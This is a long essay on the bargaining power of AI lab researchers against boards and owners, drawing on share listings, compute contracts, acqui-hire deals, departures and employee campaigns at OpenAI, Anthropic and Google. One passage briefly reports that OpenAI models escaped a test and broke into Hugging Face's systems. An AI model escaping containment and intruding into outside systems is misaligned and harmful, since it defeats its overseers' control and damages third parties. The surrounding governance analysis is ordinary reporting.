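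Before a listing, an employee might stay in a job she dislikes because she doesn't know when she can sell her shares or for how much. A listing also removes that reason to stay. Financial advisers told The Information, according to Huxiu, that many of Anthropic's staff were extremely confident in the company but wanted cash soon because the price was so volatile. Wanting cash is sensible for people whose salary and savings depend on one company, and it doesn't mean that they plan to leave. But once they have sold, they can afford to take a lower-paid job or stop working.

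In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Shai Bernstein (2015) compared American companies that went public with others that filed to do so but withdrew. Since companies may withdraw because they are weaker, he used stock market swings just after filing, which affect whether a company lists but have little to do with its research. Skilled inventors left the companies that listed, and the inventors who stayed produced less valuable patents. The listed companies replaced some of what they lost by attracting new inventors and buying inventions from outside.

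Anthropic might lose people in the same way. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility on the day of the listing. By early December the shares had traded for only two weeks, and most employees had been allowed to sell at most a tenth of theirs. Departures are more likely after the 2026 results, when employees can sell much more.

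## What a company still has after its researchers leave

If many of Anthropic's researchers leave once they can sell more of their shares, the company would still have its brand, its models' weights, its code and the records of past experiments. It would also have money. At the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It would keep its customers too, at least for a while. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts 11,900 businesses that each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

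AI researchers can't work without expensive resources that somebody else owns. This is the best argument against the strong claim that ownership means little where people are the key asset. An advertising agency owns very few resources of this kind.

### What labs spend on computers and on people

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, broke down the spending of the labs MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are estimates from press reports and don't separate pay from other costs.

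| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Computing to serve customers | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | At most $2.9 billion | $48 million | $72 million |
| Computing as a share of all spending | 70% | 57% | 62% |

Each lab spent at least twice as much on computing as on staff, and computing bills have grown since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 don't show staff costs separately, but *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2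 billion that year, more than its revenue of $13.07 billion.

These comparisons understate what staff receive, because accountants generally record shares at their value on the day the company grants them. Computing costs Anthropic more than its staff each year, but the $232 billion of shares that employees held at the listing price would pay for almost six years of computing at the third-quarter rate.

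The need for computers affects what researchers and their lab can each do if they part. Researchers who want to start their own lab must first get computers. Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $2 billion in 2025, which would pay for less than three weeks of Anthropic's current computing. A lab that owns its computers can rent them out or hire other people to use them.

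In the bargaining example, the owner of the firm of stars got 20 of the 100 that the firm earned. Suppose the firm now needs a large cluster of computers, and the owner has one that would bring in 40 a year in rent. The owner's outside option rises from 10 to 50. Without the cluster, the staff could earn only 40 elsewhere instead of 70. The owner's share rises to (100 + 50 − 40)/2 = 55.

The example assumes that the owner owns the cluster rather than renting it. A lab that rents its computers at the market price gains little by keeping them after its researchers leave, because it could only rent them out for about what it pays. The cost of computers also does little to stop researchers from moving to another big lab. Noam Shazeer and John Jumper didn't have to raise money to leave Google in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had computers for them to use.

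### How long a model keeps its value

A company can keep selling access to a trained model after the people who made it have left. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in $6 billion between August and December 2025, the lifetime of its model GPT-5. Running the models for users cost about $4 billion in computing, and staff cost about $1 billion. If most of the researchers had resigned in August, OpenAI could probably still have collected much of that revenue.

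But a newer model replaced GPT-5 after about four months, and customers notice when a lab falls behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz connects Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 with a period when its models compared poorly with competitors' models. Revenue still grew by 47% in three months, after growing by 144% in the previous three. Anthropic still had its researchers, and a lab that had lost them would probably lose customers much faster.

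The outside option of a lab whose researchers have left depends on how quickly it can rebuild its team. Suppose its revenue would halve every six months without new models. It would still have half its revenue if rebuilding took six months, but only an eighth if it took eighteen. Good records of past experiments would speed up the rebuilding.

### What was left of three start-ups

Licensing-and-hiring deals give some idea of what the remaining assets are worth, because the buyer takes the key people and leaves the company behind.

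In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders of Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, and most of its roughly 70 employees. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft paid about $620 million to license Inflection's technology and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection's investors got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they put in. On paper, the company's legal claims over its departing staff made up less than 5% of the price, although the two sides could label the money however they liked. Inflection kept its models and Pi, but under a new chief executive it turned to business software and stopped trying to build the most advanced models.

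Under a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI in August 2024, Google hired Shazeer, his co-founder Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of the start-up's 130 staff. The money bought out the investors at about two and a half times the company's previous valuation, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars. The remaining employees ended up owning the company. They stopped training their own large models, which had become too expensive, and built on models that other companies had released for anyone to use. Character.AI still had about 20 million monthly users in 2025.

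OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a coding tool, for about $3 billion, but the agreement lapsed in July 2025. Google immediately paid $2.4 billion for a licence to Windsurf's technology and hired about 40 people, including the chief executive, Varun Mohan. According to TechCrunch, about half of the money went to investors and half to the people Google hired. At first, many of the roughly 250 employees who stayed behind got nothing.

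Three days later Cognition, another coding start-up, bought what was left for a reported $250 million. It got the product, the brand, more than 350 business customers and $82 million in annual revenue. Cognition gave all the remaining employees a share of the proceeds, but within weeks it dismissed 30 of them and offered the other 200 money to leave.

Google paid about ten times as much for 40 people and a licence to the technology as Cognition paid for the rest of Windsurf. That ratio exaggerates the value of the people, because Google's payment also covered the licence and the investors' cooperation, while Cognition bought a company that had just lost its leaders and could not wait for a better offer. It does show that a small part of the staff held the leverage at Windsurf.

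All three products survived, but Inflection and Character.AI stopped competing at the frontier. This partly supports the strong claim, but the owners agreed to all three deals and were paid for them. California law would have allowed the employees to leave without any payment to the owners, yet the buyers still paid for the technology and for protection against lawsuits.

### Three labs that lost their leaders

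OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever, Murati, the co-founder John Schulman and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, in 2024. Only three of its eleven founders remained at the end of the year. Its revenue still rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. In November 2026 it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

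OpenAI coped with the departures partly because it had well-trained deputies. Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned in protest in November 2023 and come back with Altman, took over from Sutskever as chief scientist. The departures also took place over several months, so each successor could rely on colleagues who already knew the work. Finally, OpenAI's investors were willing to cover an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. A company that had to fund itself from revenue might have found the same departures much harder to absorb.

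By the end of March 2026, all eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders had left his lab, xAI (The Next Web, 2026). Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Fortune, 2026). His rocket company, SpaceX, had bought xAI shortly before. The lab still had SpaceX's money, the users of the social network X, and Colossus, a cluster of more than 200,000 Nvidia chips.

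Six months later those assets were earning a lot. The AI division's revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the growth to computer leases, the purchase of the coding company Cursor, the chatbot Grok, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. Much of this is income from renting computers to other labs and from a business SpaceX bought, so it is a poor measure of whether xAI's own research recovered.

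Musk's case shows what an owner's outside option can look like. After losing his founding researchers, he could still earn money from the computers because other companies' researchers needed them. This required a very rich owner, since the division spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings in one quarter, more than twice its revenue.

Thinking Machines Lab had much less to rely on when its researchers left. After Andrew Tulloch moved to Meta in 2025, two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with a colleague, Sam Schoenholz (Keegan, in *Two cofounders leave Thinking Machines Lab to return to OpenAI*). Murati replaced Zoph, who had been chief technology officer, with Soumith Chintala, a creator of the widely used AI programming tool PyTorch, according to Outlook Business. Statsenko (2026) reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится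 привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left by November 2026.

The company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It admitted that Inkling was "not the strongest model available today, closed or open" (Fortune, 2026). A second model, Inkling 2 Small, followed in November and is designed mainly to make it easier for customers to train their own versions, according to Sun (2026) in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*.

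The departures do not seem to have put investors off. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, compared with $12 billion in 2025. But OpenAI's valuation rose about fourfold between spring 2025 and November 2026, so Thinking Machines' increase may mostly reflect general enthusiasm for AI companies. Thinking Machines had not yet released a model of its own when its co-founders left, so investors were probably betting on Murati and the people who stayed with her.

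Each of these labs survived losing people whom outsiders considered essential, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. They all had money to pay for computers and new staff. The three cases are good evidence that a lab can replace leaders who leave one or a few at a time. But none of the labs lost most of its workforce in a week, so the cases are only weak evidence that OpenAI's board could have held out in 2023.

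### When the assets strengthen somebody else

Valuable assets help a board only if it controls them, and many labs rent their computing power. OpenAI, for example, relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $269 billion with Microsoft, Google and Amazon over the next decade, whether or not it uses the computers. It can leave these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaks them (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Tully calculates that about 70% of Anthropic's $630 billion in computing contracts cannot be cancelled.

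If Anthropic's researchers walked out, the company would still owe the money due under its computing contracts. It might be able to transfer the computing capacity to somebody else while computers are scarce. If demand for computers had fallen, the contracts would make the company's outside option worse, because it would have to pay for idle machines while the board looked for new staff. A company that had bought its machines outright would already have paid for them.

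Suppliers can also put pressure on a board without a vote. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing, but it can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon's extra $15 billion arrives in steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A walk-out that hurt revenue could therefore delay some of this funding just when the company needed cash to rebuild. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also reports Anthropic's warning that these suppliers are competitors and might "prioritize their own compute needs".

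The contracts with SpaceX are looser. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk, who runs a competing lab, could then take back a large part of Anthropic's computing capacity. But SpaceX would lose Anthropic's payments, which should reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, once all the capacity is ready. That is more than SpaceX's whole AI division took in during the third quarter. Each side could seriously harm the other, so neither has an obvious advantage.

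Anthropic is trying to depend less on any one supplier. It can run its models on four kinds of chips, and it plans to equip its own data centres in buildings that partners manage. Smaller labs have less choice. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI labs use, may provide about half of the $5 billion to $6 billion that Thinking Machines wants to raise (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). A board that fell out with such an investor would risk losing its funding and its place in the queue for chips.

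In other companies, the assets that remain strengthen a founder. Musk controls SpaceX, so when his co-founders at xAI left, the Colossus supercomputer strengthened his position rather than that of any independent director.

Anthropic divides power in a more complicated way. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. That share carries no right to profit, which makes it an extreme case of Hart's distinction between control and a claim on income. Employees have a separate class of share that carries votes on a few matters.

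Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's directors could end up in a dispute with the people who run the computers and train the models. The company would own all the chips and cash, but the directors could use them against the founders only while they kept their board seats.

### When AI does more of the research

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing part of their research. According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in Anthropic's share prospectus centers on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company selling shares has an incentive to sound optimistic about how well this will work.

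On one reading, researchers will lose leverage as AI models take over some of their tasks. A company needs a researcher's consent to use her skill, but it needs no one's consent to use a model it owns. Each task that moves from a researcher to a model turns some human capital into company property. AI agents also leave written records of what they tried, so the company loses less know-how when people leave. The company gains better alternatives to keeping a researcher, while researchers who leave lose access to internal models that are better than the ones on sale.

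On another reading, the few people who are still needed will matter more. If 1,000 researchers do equal shares of a lab's work and ten leave, the lab loses 1% of its output. If AI does most of the work and 50 people direct it, the lab loses a fifth of its output when ten of them leave and nobody can take over. Fifty people can also agree on a joint threat more easily than 1,000, and a competitor can more easily afford to hire them all.

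The right reading depends on whether AI can also direct the research, including choosing problems and deciding which experiments are worth their cost. OpenAI and Anthropic still thought Shazeer and Jumper worth hiring in the summer of 2026, so they apparently wanted people to do some of this work. For now, automation probably gives most employees less power and a few senior ones more. In that case, a letter with 700 signatures would worry a board mainly if the people who direct the AI had signed it.

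That could change if AI becomes as good at these decisions as the people who now make them. Researchers who expect AI to replace them have a reason to use their leverage soon, and a board that expects the same has a reason to put off a confrontation.

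## What AI lab staff have used their leverage for

Researchers who could easily leave a lab can change what it does without leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave.

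But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries were taking their customers, because the government covered the losses and the customers who would have complained loudest had already switched. A lab could lose its most worried researchers in the same way. Hirschman also pointed out that switching achieves little when all the competitors have the same fault. A researcher who thinks every leading lab is moving too fast can't fix that by joining another one.

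Hirschman's theory covers how people press for change, but not which change they want. AI researchers might want their lab to be more careful or to make more money.

### The argument that shares make staff push for profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that AI lab staff will push for money. It builds on Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of "amoral drift" in listed companies. Suppose shares in a clean company are worth $10, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $12. A shareholder who hates pollution may still sell, because her few shares barely affect the outcome and she doesn't feel responsible for it. Directors who want to keep control then have the company pollute, so that no bidder can promise higher profits.

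OpenAI and Anthropic tried to limit the pressure for profit by protecting their boards from shareholders. The chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Start-ups have little cash, so both labs paid employees and big suppliers partly in shares. The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as investors do and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power.

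An employee who is paid only a salary has reason to prefer a cautious employer, because she could lose her job if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds. Owning shares gives her part of the gain. AI developers also have less to fear from a failed gamble than most people, because other companies would quickly hire them.

The chapter's main evidence is the rise in OpenAI's valuation, from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, and what its staff did in November 2023, when investors were backing out of a share sale and employees threatened to leave. (The chapter calls the rise nearly 300%, but the figures imply about 176%.) It cites research on how shares affect employees in general, but has no direct evidence of why OpenAI's staff signed their letter. It says it "can only speculate" about how the board came to misjudge them.

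Hart and Zingales's own reasoning also suggests an objection. Their shareholder ignores the pollution because her decision hardly matters. A researcher whom the lab can't easily replace knows that her decision does matter, so she has more reason to act on her conscience. Owning shares might therefore lead her to favour profit, while her importance to the lab makes her more willing to act against it.

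### Project Maven and what came after

Google's employees owned shares too, and in 2018 some of them campaigned against a contract that brought the company revenue. It was for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April the New York Times reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. About a dozen resigned, according to Gizmodo. In June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google then published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons.

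Conceding cost Google little money. Gizmodo reported that the contract was worth at least $9 million, and Google's parent company made about $30 billion in profit that year, although internal emails suggested that Maven could lead to much more military work. The concession didn't last, because Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

In 2024, Google employees held sit-ins to demand that the company drop Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people, according to the organisers.

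### How OpenAI's president came to cancel a donation

In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna promised $50 million to Leading the Future, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and it campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that it spent about $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law and who narrowly lost his race for Congress.

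Some of OpenAI's researchers were unhappy about this. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* relays an employee's account of a tense meeting in May 2026, where staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the fund. Lehane had advised on setting up the fund.

According to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed a public statement to staff on 1 June. The statement, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), describes Brockman's support as personal and adds, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." Two researchers publicly welcomed it. But in May the head of a group affiliated with the fund had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project,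 which OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied.

By July, seven employees had also given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that and at least $228,000 more to other safety-minded campaigns. Employees' shares may well have made gifts of this size possible, in which case equity pay helped finance opposition to the company's president. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' donations matched the politics of Anthropic, their company's main competitor.

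These sums could not have decided an election. Leading the Future had raised about $75.8 million by the end of June, roughly a hundred times as much as Guardrails Alliance. The donations probably mattered more as public evidence that people who study AI's risks disagreed with Brockman.

Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told staff at the end of September that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. The employees had got much of what they wanted, but late, since he had already given the first $25 million and the elections were about five weeks away. Yildirim mentions an intense backlash, which may not have come only from staff. Cancelling the gift also cost OpenAI nothing and saved Brockman $25 million.

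### Regulation and the Pentagon

Staff also get some of the credit for OpenAI's new attitude to regulation. In spring 2026 the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Transformer reports that employees expressed disappointment, and that within weeks OpenAI withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) endorsed four Californian bills on independent safety assessments, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them.

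Lehane attributes the change to the "recent jump in capabilities" of AI models. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson similarly says that the company values internal debate but ultimately bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology. But people close to the labs told Curi that executives had come to think some regulation was inevitable, so they tried to shape it instead of resisting it.

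These explanations are hard to separate, because employees and executives were reacting to the same events. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The break-in would have alarmed politicians and executives even if no researcher had complained.

The best evidence for staff influence is a remark by an OpenAI investor, who told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers. If executives believe this, researchers can get results without threatening to resign. But this is one anonymous investor's opinion. Endorsing the four Californian bills was also a fairly small concession because they had already passed the legislature, although the governor still had to decide whether to sign them.

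Researchers can also limit the deals a lab makes with a government. Anthropic clashed with senior American officials earlier in 2026 and then tried to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. Curi reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated the effort, but doesn't explain what they objected to or whether the terms changed. A source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, while a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner. Frustrated officials may find it convenient to blame a company's employees, so the complaint is only modest evidence of researchers' power.

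### A petition that the bosses signed

In July 2026 employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research. At least 1,171 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's two most senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen.

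A cross-company petition suits the problem Hirschman described. If one lab slowed down alone, its rivals could overtake it, and a researcher who left in protest would have to choose among those same rivals. The signatories therefore ask for tools that could slow every lab. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic backed the petition almost immediately.

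That quick support makes the petition a poor example of staff overruling their employers. It didn't ask the labs themselves to do anything, and nobody threatened to leave. Meta is a more interesting case. Its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the idea, so the most senior researcher's signature evidently didn't settle the company's position.

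### Google DeepMind's ban on criticism

In the autumn of 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind asked to be allowed to talk publicly about the dangers of AI. Their contracts forbade them to criticise the company, even after they left. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relays a Washington Post report, Google said it did not plan to enforce the ban against former employees. Google began removing the clause from new contracts but left it in the old ones.

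So the people who had asked for the change were still bound by the clause on paper. One employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate people. Google could easily have removed that worry by releasing everyone in writing, as OpenAI did for most of its former employees in 2024.

### The safety team that did not get its computers

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team called Superalignment, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Goldman (2024) reports in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that the company didn't keep this promise. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

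Few people could do this safety research, but OpenAI controlled the computers they needed. It could therefore restrict their research without dismissing anyone, which is the kind of power over people that Hart attributes to owners of assets. Keeping its promise to supply chips for the research also meant having fewer for training or running products.

The researchers also left separately. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned in the same month, wrote that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them. Six months earlier, hundreds of employees had jointly supported Sam Altman. Within two weeks of Leike's resignation, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee, but Altman was one of its first members and it didn't revive the team.

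OpenAI kept hiring after these departures, and two years later 394 of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Hirschman's example of the railways suggests that the company should have become quieter after the departures, and it may have done for a while. But a lab that needs more researchers can't easily avoid hiring some who share the concerns of those who left.

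### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data, and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders cited his concerns when he promised a bill to pause AI development.

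Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. Giving up that money made it harder to dismiss his warning as promotion for Anthropic before its shares went on sale. His departure also shows that unvested pay doesn't keep everyone from leaving.

Several colleagues supported Coxon while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei, Coxon's former boss, then replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

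Yet Anthropic went on training more powerful models. Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down together, and President Trump dismissed such calls as a "HOAX". *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen interviews, that staff at both companies were still saying in November that executives ignored their concerns. Some staff wanted all new training to stop. Wright notes that neither company needs the government's permission to slow down.

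After Anthropic listed its shares that month, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Employees can now quote that promise to him, but he and the board still decide how long is necessary.

Coxon seems to have failed to stop the training because he and Amodei disagreed more about what one lab should do than about the danger. Amodei already believed that AI could be very dangerous, and one more researcher's departure gave him no new reason to think that OpenAI, Google or a Chinese lab would stop if Anthropic did.

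### The dismissal of three safety researchers

News that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers broke on 1 October, a day after the first report that Brockman had dropped his gift. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang had co-led a programme that sets out the evidence for a model's safety. Wang had also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition used.

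OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, violated its policies and broken its trust. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific reasons. On 9 October, OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

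The researchers dispute this account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni discussed this work with board members and executives, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

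Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three fired researchers deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article on OpenAI's latest model. They also accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

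Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers' account is much more detailed, but OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information. If OpenAI is right, this was ordinary discipline and is little evidence of how the company treats dissent, but the researchers' account would mean that the company punished people for doing their jobs in a way that had been acceptable a month earlier.

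In either case OpenAI could dismiss three people and keep everyone else. Their letter ends with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a line that employees had posted in support of Altman in November 2023. That was true of nearly the whole staff together, but the company had clearly decided that it could manage without these three. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations, but it didn't ask for their jobs back.

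The dismissals could affect many more people than the three who lost their jobs. Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably avoid some that are, and Wang warned colleagues that they could be next. It is now riskier to speak up but no harder to leave, so if Hirschman's theory applies, some people who would have stayed to argue may now leave.

### Why some campaigns worked

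The cases differ in how many people took part and how much they asked for. The costs in this table are rough judgments because the companies published no figures for most of them.

| Case | Who acted | Request | Cost to the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | More than 3,100 signed and about a dozen resigned | Drop a military contract | Low at first, perhaps more later | Google did not renew it |
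| Superalignment, 2024 | Two leaders and some colleagues resigned | Computers for safety research | High | OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Brockman's gift, 2026 | Seven known donors and other critics | Stop funding the super PAC | None | He cancelled the second half |
| State AI laws, 2026 | An unknown number of researchers | Support regulation | Low or moderate | OpenAI supported several bills |
| Coxon, 2026 | One resigned and several agreed | Develop AI more responsibly | Very high if it meant stopping | Anthropic kept training |
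| DeepMind contracts, 2026 | An unknown number of researchers | Allow criticism | Low | Google changed only new contracts |

The number of people making a demand is a poor guide to whether it succeeds. Seven donors and their allies got further with Brockman than a much larger group of worried staff got with the demand to stop training. How hard the people are to replace is also a poor guide. Coxon and Leike were probably at least as hard to replace as most of the people who signed the Maven letter.

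Unity among staff seems to matter more. Coxon had public support, but his colleagues didn't resign with him. The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 went one or a few at a time, so the company never faced losing the teams that built its products. Staff also disagree about what a lab should do. Many who want regulation would still oppose a halt because they think the risks are manageable or expect a less careful competitor to take the lead.

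The cost of the concession fits the results best. A company has reason to give way when that costs less than it expects to lose by refusing. Suppose a lab expects ten researchers to resign if it refuses a request, and each departure would cost it $50 million in delays and hiring. It should accept a request that costs $100 million and refuse one that costs $2 billion. To win the $2 billion request, more than 40 researchers would have to be ready to leave. Fewer might be enough if they formed a whole team, because the company would also lose their working relationships.

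Another explanation for this pattern is that companies often take popular steps that require little sacrifice, so staff may get credit for decisions that executives would have made without them. This makes OpenAI's support for regulation the most doubtful success. Brockman's decision is easier to attribute to staff because he announced it to them after months of criticism, but the elections and the public backlash may also have influenced it.

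The record also doesn't refute the claim that shares make staff push for profit, because most of the successful requests put little of the employees' own wealth at risk. Backing a safety bill is unlikely to halve the value of a lab's shares, and slowing every lab together would hurt each one less than slowing alone. The few people who care most can often win such arguments because their colleagues have little reason to oppose them.

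Stopping training at one lab would be different, because everyone who owns shares in it could lose a lot of money. Some employees might accept that loss, as Coxon accepted losing his options, but a mass threat to resign would need hundreds of colleagues to accept it too.

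## Arrangements that could help a board's decision survive a walk-out

If a board ordered its lab to stop training a model, the employees' shares would probably lose value, and hundreds of people might threaten to leave. The board could keep to its decision if it could bear to lose them, or if most of them had nowhere better to go. To help the board, an arrangement usually has to make a walk-out less damaging to it or make leaving less attractive to the staff.

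The table applies the bargaining formula to an imaginary lab that earns 100 if its staff stay. A mission board isn't bargaining over money, so the last column is only a rough guide to its leverage.

| Arrangement | Board's outside option | Staff's outside option | Board's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| The main supplier promises not to hire the staff | 10 | 55 | 27.5 |
| Every large lab promises not to hire them | 10 | 20 | 45 |
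| The board can lock the model's weights | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| The board can lock the weights, and another team is ready to use them | 40 | 50 | 45 |

### Control of the weights and computers

A board has final authority over a model's weights, but engineers hold the passwords, and the directors couldn't change them without the engineers' help. The board could have the weights encrypted and give one of the keys to an outside custodian who answers only to the directors. It could also sign the computing contracts itself, through a nonprofit parent. Staff who left would then have to train a new model, which would worsen their outside option.

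The lock does little for the board's own outside option, because directors can't run a model by themselves. If the model is already serving customers, locking it also cuts off the company's revenue. To improve its outside option, the board needs another team that could take over, perhaps from a second lab under a contract signed in advance. OpenAI's directors had only a weekend when they tried to arrange something like this with Anthropic in 2023.

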